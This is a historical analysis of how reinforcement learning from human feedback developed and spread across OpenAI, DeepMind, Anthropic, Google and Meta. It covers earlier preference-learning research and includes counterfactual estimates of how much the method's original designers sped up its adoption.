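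Outsiders also noticed OpenAI's preference for scale. In *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI’s bid to save the world*, a 2020 article, Hao put the company near one end of a spectrum of opinion, among those who thought that the necessary techniques already existed and only needed to be scaled up and assembled. She wrote that most of its breakthroughs came from applying far more computing power to ideas from other labs.

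This approach was expensive. OpenAI's founders and backers had pledged $1 billion, but the organization soon needed much more to keep up with rivals such as DeepMind. *OpenAI Under Fire* recounts that OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in early 2019 and then accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, which became its preferred partner for selling its research. In December 2020, Brockman told Tech Brew that GPT-3 and its developer interface were the company's first general-purpose AI system with immediate commercial prospects (*On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman*, 2020).

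Microsoft's money was partly connected to the safety team's work, however. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last holdout against the investment. He was unimpressed by OpenAI's game-playing system and robotic hand, and wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a few researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which won him over just enough for the deal to go ahead. The safety team had helped to enlarge GPT-2, the model helped to bring in Microsoft's money, and the money paid for the computer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. This is the most plausible way for a modest push in 2018 to have had a large effect by 2020. But the rest of Microsoft's leadership already supported an investment, and nobody can say whether Gates would have blocked it after a weaker demonstration.

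The forecasting work that Olah mentioned probably did more for GPT-3 than RLHF did. Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, led a study of how a language model's performance depends on the amount of training text, the amount of computing and the number of parameters. The relationships, known as scaling laws, were regular enough that a lab could estimate the benefit of a bigger model before paying for it. Kaplan, Amodei and their colleagues published them in January 2020, so competitors could use them too. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Hao's 2025 book, lists scaling laws, alongside RLHF and code generation, as a safety project that later brought OpenAI commercial success. The group had wanted forecasts partly to persuade people to worry about AI, but the forecasts were also a strong argument for spending more on it.

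### Removing the plan, the people or the company

Estimates of how much later large language models would have come differ mainly because people imagine removing different things.

| What is missing | What remains | Likely effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| The plan to use human feedback | Amodei, his team and their other reasons for scaling | GPT-2 perhaps smaller or somewhat later; little change to GPT-3 |
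| Amodei and his safety team | Radford, Sutskever, Altman and Brockman; probably Microsoft's money | More gradual growth; GPT-3 smaller or later |
| OpenAI | Google, DeepMind, Meta and Chinese companies | A delay of at least a few years, by some critics' guess |
| The whole AI safety movement | Large technology companies, with no lab aiming at general intelligence | Serious scaling only in the mid-2020s, in one imagined history |

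The critics behind the third row belong to the AI safety community and argue openly for one side. They guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and they blame Amodei's circle for removing most of the obstacles.

Hao's reporting supports the part about OpenAI. After GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not follow his advice until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta asked for resources and did not get them. DeepMind did move more resources to language models, as Irving had already recommended in a memo there. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion without a clear picture of the product and its uses. Companies that hesitated after seeing GPT-3 would have been unlikely to build it first.

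Google trained PaLM, a model even larger than GPT-3, before ChatGPT came out. PaLM came after GPT-3, so it doesn't show what Google would have done unprompted, but it does suggest that Google was less cautious than the critics' guess requires. A bigger problem with blaming the safety researchers for the whole delay is that a scenario without OpenAI also removes the work that Sutskever, Altman and Radford did there.

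In the discussion of his history, Christiano also argued that people were crediting single events with enormous effects on AI investment, when that investment also depended on OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to pay, Google's early decision not to scale aggressively and how well transformers turned out to work. If either Sutskever or Amodei alone could have persuaded OpenAI to scale, removing one of them would have changed little, though removing both might have changed a great deal. Christiano still thought the involvement of safety-minded people in training language models was a more serious argument against their work than anything about RLHF. His critic Oliver Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had raised total investment in AI more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. If Habryka is right, even a small influence on GPT-3 may have mattered more than a large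 influence on the method used to tune it.

The imagined history in the last row has no DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Cloud companies quietly introduce language models as office infrastructure, and the models reach ordinary businesses in 2025. Companies rarely collect human preferences, because the data is expensive and compliance departments can use lists of banned words instead. Eventually researchers find that reinforcement learning from preferences reduces customer complaints, and vendors sell it as "variance control". Spending on training doesn't reach billions of dollars until 2027, when chips are much better, so progress then speeds up sharply. The writer says explicitly that this history is not evidence.

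The argument's weakest assumption is that the three companies exist entirely because of worries about safety. Their founders also wanted to build powerful AI, and some would presumably have tried without those worries. The claim about preference data holds up better, but only for small models. Reinforcement learning added little to the computing cost of InstructGPT, so a company that could afford GPT-3 could easily afford to tune it. Paying dozens of contractors takes a much larger share of the budget at a company with a small, cheap model. Such a company might well have been satisfied with a blacklist for several years, but some customers would still have wanted a model that followed instructions, which a blacklist could not give them.

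For RLHF, the date of GPT-3 matters less than when labs had models of one to ten billion parameters, a size that other labs reached soon after GPT-2. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" described GPT-3 as ten times larger than any previous model of its kind, and the previous largest, which Microsoft trained in early 2020, had about 17 billion parameters. Microsoft's researchers had seen GPT-2 and might have been slower without it. If OpenAI had lacked Amodei's whole team, a reasonable estimate is that models large enough for RLHF would have arrived several months to perhaps two years later. If the team had lacked only the idea of RLHF, the delay would probably have been shorter, because Radford wanted a larger model and Amodei already believed in scale.

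## Work on human feedback by researchers outside the designers' circle

Even with a large enough language model, a lab would have needed a method for training it on human judgments, and researchers other than the designers were also working on such methods. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that others had already considered their basic approach, and they cited more than a dozen papers. They claimed credit for scaling the approach up to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks.

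### Robots and games

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2009. A person watches a program act, in the game Tetris for example, and signals approval or disapproval. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), TAMER treats the feedback as −1, 0 or 1 and trains a model to predict it by reducing the error

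$$\delta = H - \hat{h}(s, a)$$

where H is the person's feedback and ĥ(s, a) is the model's prediction for action a in situation s. People react with a delay, so the system also has to work out which recent action the feedback was about.

The original TAMER takes only the person's immediate reaction into account, as *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, while a later version adds up the predicted reactions over time. The original closely resembles Christiano's 2014 thought experiment, in which Arthur takes the action he expects Hugh to rate most highly. Knox and Stone had built a simple version of Arthur five years earlier, but theirs predicted a quick reaction, whereas Christiano wanted the rating Hugh would give after long consideration.

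Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag came closer to the 2017 method. Christiano and colleagues said their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as papers by Akrour's group from 2012 and 2014. In those papers a person compared whole runs of behavior, and the system worked out a reward from the choices. The tasks were small, some of them discrete problems and others continuous movement with four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). The researchers could therefore write the reward as a weighted sum of hand-coded features, and the system had to learn only the weights. This works as long as somebody can list in advance everything that matters, which is hard for the pixels of a video game.

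The idea of comparing short clips came from Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who published it in 2012. Christiano and colleagues closely copied their way of asking for feedback. But Wilson's group used a statistical model instead of human judges to produce the answers, and the system used the same model to interpret them, so the experiments could not show whether the method would work with real people. The group also assumed that the reward measured how close the behavior came to some unknown ideal policy, and did not use reinforcement learning to produce the behavior.

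Also in 2012, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues published a formal framework for reinforcement learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards. That same year, Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues applied preference learning to language, using it to control a dialogue system. By 2017 the field was known as preference-based reinforcement learning, and Christian Wirth, Akrour, Gerhard Neumann and Fürnkranz had published a survey of its methods.

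The 2017 paper worked at a much larger scale. Its simulated robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and its Atari systems used no hand-coded features. The researchers included a simple pendulum-balancing task to represent the difficulty of earlier work. They gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but needed less than ten times as much human time, because a clip of one or two seconds is much quicker to judge than a whole run. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. Some earlier systems learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which rules out games that take thousands of hours to learn.

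Somebody else would probably have combined deep reinforcement learning with human feedback soon. Deep reinforcement learning on Atari games dates only from 2013, so researchers had not had long to try. Christiano and colleagues placed their paper in a recent trend of scaling up reward learning, alongside work on learning from demonstrations. *Deep TAMER* came out three months later, in September 2017, and replaced TAMER's simple model of human feedback with a deep network. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a system to play Atari Bowling. The systems outplayed those trained by leading deep reinforcement learning methods and, in most cases, their own trainers. Three months is little time to copy an idea, run experiments on people and write up the results, so the two projects probably overlapped.

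*Deep TAMER* solved a slightly different problem. Its trainers gave feedback in real time, which is practical for 15 minutes of Bowling but not for the 70 hours of experience behind OpenAI's backflip. Still, for games and robots, the designers look fairly replaceable. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the 2017 paper, in its section on human preferences, as a more recent work that made earlier methods compatible with deep reinforcement learning. The groups also knew each other's work. Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who co-wrote one of the earlier papers that Christiano and colleagues cited, read drafts of the 2017 paper.

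### Translations rated by people

Researchers working on translation and summarization turned to human feedback because automatic scores measure quality poorly and human-written reference texts are expensive, not because of AI safety. They were already using reinforcement learning to train systems to score well on measures such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, which count how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. Ryan Lowe, who later led the InstructGPT team with Jan Leike, co-authored a 2017 paper on this kind of training.

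A group around Stefan Riezler at Heidelberg University had been working since 2016 on training translation systems from feedback. In its early work, a system produced translations, received a score for one or a preference between two, and adjusted itself. The users were simulated, and even when they never made a mistake, learning from preferences took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, April 2018) reported the first test with real customers, using data from eBay. Julia Kreutzer, a doctoral student in Riezler's group, did the work as an intern at the company. Customers on eBay's Spanish site could rate the translated title of a product from one to five stars, and the study used 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. The ratings were nearly useless. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles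 again, their scores had no correlation with the customers' scores. A customer who gave one star may have disliked the product, the picture or the purchase. The researchers also trained a reward model on the stars, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at only about 0.10, compared with 0.87 for a model trained on an automatic score.

Clicks worked better as feedback. When a customer searched in Spanish and then clicked on a translated title, the researchers scored the title by the share of its words that also appeared in the search. Training on about 164,000 such cases improved the translations significantly. But the researchers were surprised that the reinforcement methods had trouble beating the much simpler method of picking out the translations with good feedback and fine-tuning on them as if they were correct.

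The eBay result left open whether human ratings were too noisy in general or whether those particular ratings were bad. A month later, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested this under controlled conditions in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Sixteen university students rated 800 German-to-English translations of TED talk sentences on a five-point scale, and another 14 compared the same translations in pairs. The researchers trained reward models on both kinds of judgment and used those models to train a translation system by reinforcement learning.

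| Training | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| None on TED talks | 27.0 |
| Directly on the 800 rated translations | 27.5 |
| Against a reward model fitted to comparisons | 27.8 |
| Against a reward model fitted to ratings | 28.1 |

The gain of 1.1 points was modest, since fine-tuning on a full set of human translations of TED talks would have gained up to seven. But the experiment combined the main parts of RLHF on text (human judgments, a learned reward model and reinforcement learning against that model) 16 months before OpenAI's first RLHF results with GPT-2. The reward model also roughly doubled the benefit of the same 800 ratings. Because 800 ratings are too few to train such a model, four out of five of its training batches came from other translations with automatic scores.

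Agreement among the students was about equally low for ratings and comparisons. When the researchers kept only the eight raters who were most consistent with themselves, agreement on the ratings rose from 0.28 to 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although training on the filtered ratings hardly improved the translations. The Heidelberg researchers emphasized reliable labels before OpenAI's team learned the same lesson from its "smart copiers" in 2019. But they favored ratings over comparisons, while OpenAI's researchers had found that people could not give consistent ratings. In Heidelberg, ratings worked better than comparisons once the researchers had corrected for each rater's habits. If the method had spread from Heidelberg, developers might well have asked people for ratings instead of comparisons.

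### Summaries and conversation

Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych at the Technical University of Darmstadt wanted to cut the hundreds of thousands of rounds. In August 2018, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL*, split the problem in two. A program first shows a user pairs of summaries and learns to rank all possible summaries from the choices, using the Bradley–Terry model. It then runs reinforcement learning against the ranking, with the user no longer involved. The reward for a summary y is the share of all possible summaries that it beats:

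$$r(y) = \frac{B(y)}{N}$$

Here N is the number of possible summaries, and B(y) is how many of them the user would like less than y. A summary the user would prefer to 9,000 out of 10,000 alternatives gets a reward of 0.9. Because the ranking can score any number of summaries, a few comparisons can provide rewards for many summaries. The researchers tested the ranking stage with 10 to 100 comparisons.

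Most of these tests used simulated users, some of whom answered at random 10% or 30% of the time. The 2018 experiments ran on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. A longer study, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019), reported that real users could easily give reliable preferences and that the method also beat its predecessor when real users were giving the feedback. However, the system selected existing sentences and learned a new ranking for each set of documents, so it adapted one summary to one reader without becoming a better summarizer in general.

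The Darmstadt group moved to a general reward model in September 2019, the same month OpenAI published its GPT-2 experiments. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used 2,500 human ratings that other researchers had collected for a study of automatic metrics, covering summaries of 500 news articles. More than half of the summaries that the usual metrics picked out as good were not good according to the human raters. A reward model built on BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, had a correlation of about 0.5 with the human ratings, compared with less than 0.3 for ROUGE. Fitting the model to preferences between summaries worked slightly better than fitting it to the ratings themselves.

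The researchers then used the reward model to train summarizers. In a test with three raters and 20 articles, the summaries scored higher for 75% of the articles than those from the same system trained on ROUGE, and lower for 15%. The sample was tiny, but the difference in average rating was statistically significant.

Ziegler and colleagues called the Darmstadt work "concurrent work" and said they were interested in more tasks and a larger scale. The Darmstadt system used reinforcement learning only to train the part that picked sentences from the article. A separate part, trained to imitate reference summaries, rewrote those sentences and sometimes got the facts wrong. In one case, it credited the boxer Mayweather with a promise that his opponent Pacquiao had made. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model that wrote the text, so the same training could be used for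 any task the model could attempt.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on people's reactions in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They put more than 40 dialogue models on a public website and collected 14,232 exchanges. The reward rose when the user sounded happy, wrote more, kept talking or laughed, with laughter measured by counting each "ha". It also rose when the chatbot asked a question. A chatbot trained without a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language learned to ask a question every turn, in near gibberish. With the penalty, the total rating from paid testers rose from about 12 to between 14 and 15 out of 35, but testers did not rate the quality of these chatbots above that of the model before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's team adopted the penalty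 for GPT-2.

Jaques and colleagues thought that asking people to press buttons did not scale, and they cited the 2017 paper as an example of that approach. Users of their website could vote on individual replies but seldom did, and a chatbot trained on the votes got lower ratings than one trained on the users' mood. Their objection makes sense for a website, but a company that pays people to compare answers doesn't have this problem. An assistant trained to prolong conversations and keep people cheerful would also have been quite different from InstructGPT, so this work was as much a route to a different technique as another route to the same one.

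### How independent the work was

Three facts about each language project are relevant to whether it would have existed without the designers and could have replaced their work: whether it cites the 2017 paper, shares authors with the labs' safety teams, and led to a product.

| Work | Cites the 2017 paper | Shares authors with the safety teams | Led to a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues, eBay titles | Not in its review of earlier work | No | Used eBay's data; no launch reported |
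| Kreutzer and colleagues, TED talks | Yes, for its model of comparisons | No | None reported |
| Gao and colleagues, APRIL | Yes, as one application of preference-based methods | No | None reported |
| Böhm and colleagues, news summaries | No | No | None reported |
| Jaques and colleagues, chatbots | Yes, as an example of feedback by button | No | Research website only |

Citations are a crude measure of influence. The Heidelberg researchers took their formula for comparisons from the 2017 paper, but the formula dates from 1952, the group had worked with preferences since 2016, and its best result came from ratings. They would probably have run much the same experiment without the 2017 paper. The Darmstadt paper on summaries doesn't mention Christiano, but Gao, Meyer and Gurevych had cited him a year before, so they knew of his work. Their own line of research also led to the same approach.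 The 2017 paper seems to have had a rather small effect on these groups, though only the eBay study shows no sign of it.

Some ideas, including the short clips and the penalty for drift, also came to OpenAI from outside. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the use of RLHF on language models to Leike's research program of 2018 and the GPT-2 experiments. That is a fair account of the work that led to ChatGPT, but it starts too late as a history of the idea, since the Heidelberg experiment came out six months before Leike's program.

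### What was missing in 2019

By September 2019, people outside the safety teams had published every major part of the method. Without the designers, a workable design (I in the simple model of timing) would have been available in 2019 or perhaps 2020, no later than when several labs had models of one to ten billion parameters. The designers' early start on the idea therefore probably did little by itself to bring adoption forward.

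No outside researchers had put the parts together on a large model that generates text. The Heidelberg and MIT systems were recurrent networks, the older type that had not worked for Christiano in 2017. BERT processes text but is not built to generate it, and Böhm and colleagues did not fine-tune it because they had so little data and the computing was expensive. This gap would have been the easiest to close, because OpenAI published GPT-2 and a good student could have combined it with the Darmstadt reward model.

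Labels were harder to get. The Darmstadt group worked with 2,500 ratings that others had collected, and the Heidelberg group with 800 translations, while OpenAI used 60,000 comparisons for its first summaries. eBay had plenty of ratings but no control over the people who gave them. As late as November 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reported that researchers had hardly studied how best to learn from real-world human feedback. It also stated that no one had evaluated the reliability of the preferences used at OpenAI. This criticism is not quite fair, as both of OpenAI's summarization papers report how often labelers agreed with researchers. But OpenAI could find out what was wrong with its labels and pay for better ones, which few university groups could afford.

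Third, these researchers lacked a company that wanted the method enough to keep developing it. Groups that learned from human feedback often ended up with something closer to supervised fine-tuning. Ziegler and colleagues mention one project that asked users what a chatbot should have said and trained it on the answers, and another that learned a reward from people but then smoothed it so that ordinary supervised learning would work. At eBay, fine-tuning on well-received translations worked nearly as well as more elaborate methods. That result gave a manager in 2018 little reason to fund a reward model and a staff of trained labelers. OpenAI's own early results on language were no more encouraging, but Christiano's group continued because it wanted human feedback for reasons beyond summarization.

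## Labs that employed the designers and labs that did not

By January 2022, Google had a large model that generates text, paid raters, and the money and motive to continue the work, all of which the university groups had lacked in 2019. Google trained its chatbot LaMDA on human ratings but without reinforcement learning, and none of the designers worked on it. Two months later DeepMind, which had the same parent company, published a language model trained with RLHF. Geoffrey Irving had helped supervise that project.

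Comparing labs that employed designers with labs that did not is a rough natural experiment. All of the labs could read the same papers, so a difference between them may come from the people who worked there. But nobody assigned the designers to labs at random, and there are only five labs to compare. (Microsoft's Bing chatbot is not a sixth case, because Microsoft got the model from OpenAI.)

### DeepMind before and after Irving

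Jan Leike and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, helped invent the 2017 system, so DeepMind had designers on staff as early as OpenAI did. For years they applied human feedback to games. In their 2017 post, Leike and colleagues mentioned language only as a way people might give feedback in the future. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up whose authors included Leike, Legg, Irving and Amodei, also used video games. Later that year, Leike and colleagues set out their research program in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. None of this led DeepMind to publish a language model trained on human feedback.

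According to Hao, Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019. The date fits the GPT-2 paper of September 2019, which still listed him at OpenAI. Hao also writes that he arrived around the time GPT-3's developer interface launched, but that launch was in June 2020, eight months later. Soon after joining, Irving circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI, arguing for scaling up language models and for the "pure language hypothesis", roughly the idea that a system could become generally intelligent by learning from text alone.

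The memo does not seem to have changed DeepMind's priorities by itself. Hao writes that the lab put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. *Book review*, which discusses Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, concludes that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind. Mallaby reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute-force engineering. A memo from a newly hired safety researcher was unlikely to change that opinion.

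Irving's reasons for working on language dated from his time at OpenAI. He told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that he, Christiano and Amodei had designed safety methods in which people and machines talk problems through. They had studied these methods only as thought experiments and small mathematical models, and needed real language models to find out whether the methods worked. At DeepMind he continued the same plan of scaling up models and then tuning them.

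The first result was GopherCite, in March 2022. It was based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had published a few months earlier. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained it to answer questions and support each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. They wrote in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that their approach followed the 2017 paper and OpenAI's two papers on tuning language models. They also noted that other researchers had been developing reinforcement learning from human preferences for over a decade.

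The training had the same three stages as InstructGPT's, but Gopher, rather than contractors, wrote the answers for the first stage. Paid raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and the researchers fine-tuned Gopher on the answers that passed both tests. Raters also chose the better answer in each of about 33,000 pairs, which the researchers used to train the reward model. The researchers then repeated the process with answers written by the improved models.

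Only raters who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test questions could supply training data. Christiano's group had learned to take this kind of care with labelers in 2020 and published what it learned, so DeepMind could have found out about it without Irving.

His influence is easier to see in the choice of task. He had picked summarization at OpenAI partly because a summary seemed to depend only on the article, but he learned from further work that a good summary may explain jargon or convert a currency, which requires information from outside the article. For GopherCite he therefore wanted people to be able to ask about anything, with the model looking up what it needed. He also wanted the quotations for debate, where an argument has to end in facts that a judge can check. But others also had the idea of models looking things up. LaMDA could search for information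 and show a web address, and OpenAI's WebGPT, which DeepMind's researchers called partly concurrent work, also cited sources.

GopherCite came out 57 months after the 2017 paper and 29 months after Irving arrived at DeepMind. At OpenAI, the GPT-2 experiments had come about 27 months after his arrival. His earlier experience does not seem to have made him faster, but GopherCite was a much more ambitious system than a version of GPT-2 that continues stories in a cheerful tone, and DeepMind first had to build its own large language model. Irving worked on language models there too, and he is an author of a 2021 DeepMind paper on models that retrieve text from a huge database.

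DeepMind's early years are good evidence that employing designers was not enough. Leike and Legg had the method, a safety team and the backing of one of the richest AI labs, but they published nothing on tuning language models with human feedback in the more than two years before Irving arrived. OpenAI had Alec Radford's language models and a manager, Amodei, who wanted to use them. Leike's later career also supports this, since he helped lead InstructGPT after moving to OpenAI. He was no better a designer by then, but OpenAI had GPT-3, trained labelers and colleagues who had been working on the problem since 2018.

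Irving's case is stronger evidence that designers affected adoption. When he joined DeepMind, the lab had the method but was not applying it to language, and its first results came from projects he supervised. But GPT-3 was influencing DeepMind at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to him.

The work soon depended less on Irving. According to the GopherCite paper, he was one of five people who designed and developed its training scheme. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., September 2022) presented Sparrow, a chatbot based on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Irving was one of its three supervisors. Six other people designed and built the reinforcement learning, and three of them built the reward models with another colleague.

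Sparrow had 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Raters chose the best of several replies, and in a separate task they tried to get the chatbot to break a rule they were shown. The researchers trained one kind of reward model on the choices and another on the rule violations, then used both in reinforcement learning. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the conversations where people tried to make it do so. When it gave a factual answer with evidence, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time.

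Glaese and colleagues noted that their rules resembled Google's safety objectives for LaMDA, and they took the goals of a helpful and harmless assistant from Anthropic. By 2022 a project at a lab that employed designers therefore drew on work from several other labs, one of which employed none.

### Anthropic's first assistants

Anthropic began in early 2021 with seven people from OpenAI. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei said that the group's earlier work included the original research on learning from human preferences. He and Tom Brown are listed as authors on both the 2017 paper and Anthropic's first two papers on assistants.

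Even so, they didn't go straight to RLHF. They began with the easiest method available, a prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., December 2021) describes how they put 14 made-up conversations with a polite, knowledgeable assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's question and let the model continue the text. On the researchers' tests, the prompt made models of up to 52 billion parameters more helpful, honest and harmless, and it barely reduced the large models' abilities. None of the examples showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but models often avoided harmful behavior anyway. The researchers wrote that human feedback was complex and potentially costly, so they wanted to save it for goals they could not reach more easily.

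They also tested when a model that learns preferences does better than one that imitates good examples. Learning preferences worked much better for tasks like summarization, where answers range widely from bad to good, but the two methods performed about equally when an answer was simply right or wrong, such as code that either passes its tests or doesn't. A lab could have discovered this without any interest in advanced AI. It is an ordinary engineering reason to use a reward model for an assistant, because most questions people ask have better and worse answers rather than a single correct one.

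RLHF followed in April 2022, when Bai, Jones and colleagues published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had crowdworkers talk to a model that offered two replies at each turn. In one task, the workers asked for help and chose the better reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the worse one. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, but a model trained on both sets of choices could judge both. The researchers updated the reward model and the assistant about once a week and gave the crowdworkers the new version. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers said to treat this figure with caution.

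Anthropic's procedure, unlike OpenAI's, had no supervised stage on human-written answers. Its largest reward models had 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for OpenAI's. Anthropic also did not mix pretraining into the reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had done to protect its models' scores on standard tests. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered these scores for Anthropic's small models but raised them for its large ones. Anthropic's founders had evidently brought with them both the method and an understanding of which parts they could leave out.

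They also gave much of that knowledge away. Bai and colleagues released their helpfulness comparisons and reported a rule of thumb for how reward grows during training:

$$\text{gain in reward} \approx c \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

Here D_KL measures how far the trained model π has drifted from the original model π₀, and c is a constant. For much of the training, doubling the gain requires four times as much drift. Another lab could use such a curve to check whether its own training was going normally. Anthropic also used the same RLHF process to train the starting models for *Constitutional AI* (2022), its method for training with AI feedback.

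### Google and Meta before ChatGPT

LaMDA is the closest known example of a large company building an assistant without the designers. According to *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), Google labeled LaMDA's outputs for whether they were sensible, specific, interesting, safe and grounded in outside sources. It then used supervised training on these labels to teach the model both to write replies and to score them. For each user message, LaMDA generated several replies and showed the one with the highest score.

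Google had built a learned evaluator, the central part of Christiano's early proposals, but in LaMDA it used the evaluator to filter which replies a user would see. RLHF instead uses the evaluator's scores to train the model that writes the replies.

Menick and colleagues tested both approaches on GopherCite, and their results help show how much Google lost by filtering. The table gives the share of questions for which raters found the answer plausible and the quotation sufficient.

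| Method | Short factual questions | Questions that need an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61% | 46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 answers | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of many answers | 75% (of 64) | 67% (of 16) |

Filtering with the reward model helped more than reinforcement learning did. On short questions, the supervised model with a filter did best, though its lead over the combination of both methods is within the margin of error (6 to 8 points either way for each figure). Menick and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning had made the answers too similar, leaving the filter less to choose from. OpenAI's WebGPT team had seen the same thing. Google's choice was therefore reasonable in 2022.

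However, the filter requires the model to write up to 64 answers for every one that a user sees. When GopherCite wrote only one answer, reinforcement learning improved the result by about ten points on both kinds of question. A company with millions of users would have had a strong reason to eventually train the model on the scores, regardless of who worked there.

Meta also trained its chatbots of the time without reinforcement learning. People who talked to BlenderBot 3 could mark each reply as good or bad and suggest a better one. Glaese and colleagues pointed out that Meta and Google did not collect preferences between replies for BlenderBot 3 or LaMDA. Both companies relied on absolute scores, as the Heidelberg researchers had preferred to do for translations. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all asked people to compare answers. The designers and their close colleagues probably did influence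 this choice, since the labs without them had access to the same papers and chose absolute scores.

The contrast between LaMDA and GopherCite is especially useful because the two projects had much else in common. Their labs had the same parent company, published within two months of each other, and used search to make a large language model more accurate. *LaMDA* (2022) also thanks Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, for his help, so the labs were not isolated from each other. Google had employed two of the designers, Amodei and Irving, before they joined OpenAI. Irving had co-led a project on proving theorems with neural networks at Google Brain, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. Both went on to develop and apply RLHF elsewhere.

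Meta adopted RLHF in July 2023 with Llama 2. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) describes RLHF as a notable difference from the first LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists 68 authors, none of whom co-wrote the 2017 paper or OpenAI's papers on tuning language models.

### What the gaps measure

The table measures time from September 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues reported that people preferred their model's summaries to human-written ones. By then any lab could see that reinforcement learning from human feedback worked on language and could read how to use it.

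| Lab | Designers or co-authors of the 2017 paper on staff | First published language model trained with RLHF | Gap after September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Christiano, Irving, Amodei, Brown | Tuned GPT-2, September 2019 | 12 months earlier |
| DeepMind | Legg and Irving; Leike until he joined OpenAI | GopherCite, March 2022 | 18 months |
| Anthropic | Amodei, Brown | Helpful and harmless assistant, April 2022 | 19 months |
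| Google, outside DeepMind | None known on LaMDA | None by January 2022; LaMDA used no reinforcement learning | More than 16 months |
| Meta | None among Llama 2's authors | Llama 2, July 2023 | 34 months |

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three of the five labs had published language models trained with RLHF, and they were the same three that employed designers. There are ten ways to pick three labs out of five, so this match would occur by chance one time in ten. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because Anthropic's founders and Irving all came from OpenAI, which makes the three labs closer to one group of people spreading out than to three independent trials.

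ChatGPT's release had a good deal to do with when Meta adopted RLHF, so the 15 or 16 months between Meta and the two labs that OpenAI's former staff had joined or founded don't reliably measure the designers' lead time. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) describes the release as the start of a race between labs and notes that Llama 2 used a similar training approach. Meta's leaders had shown little interest in large language models before then. ChatGPT gave them a commercial reason to care, and Meta published an RLHF model less than eight months later, without the designers.

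That suggests the delay had more to do with motivation than with skill. In the simple model of timing, L includes both engineering and persuasion, and persuasion seems to have taken most of the time at Meta. But the engineering was easier in 2023 than in 2020, because OpenAI and Anthropic had by then described their procedures in detail, and a newcomer could start with comparisons that Anthropic had already paid for. Meta would therefore probably have needed more than eight months in 2020, even with the same enthusiasm.

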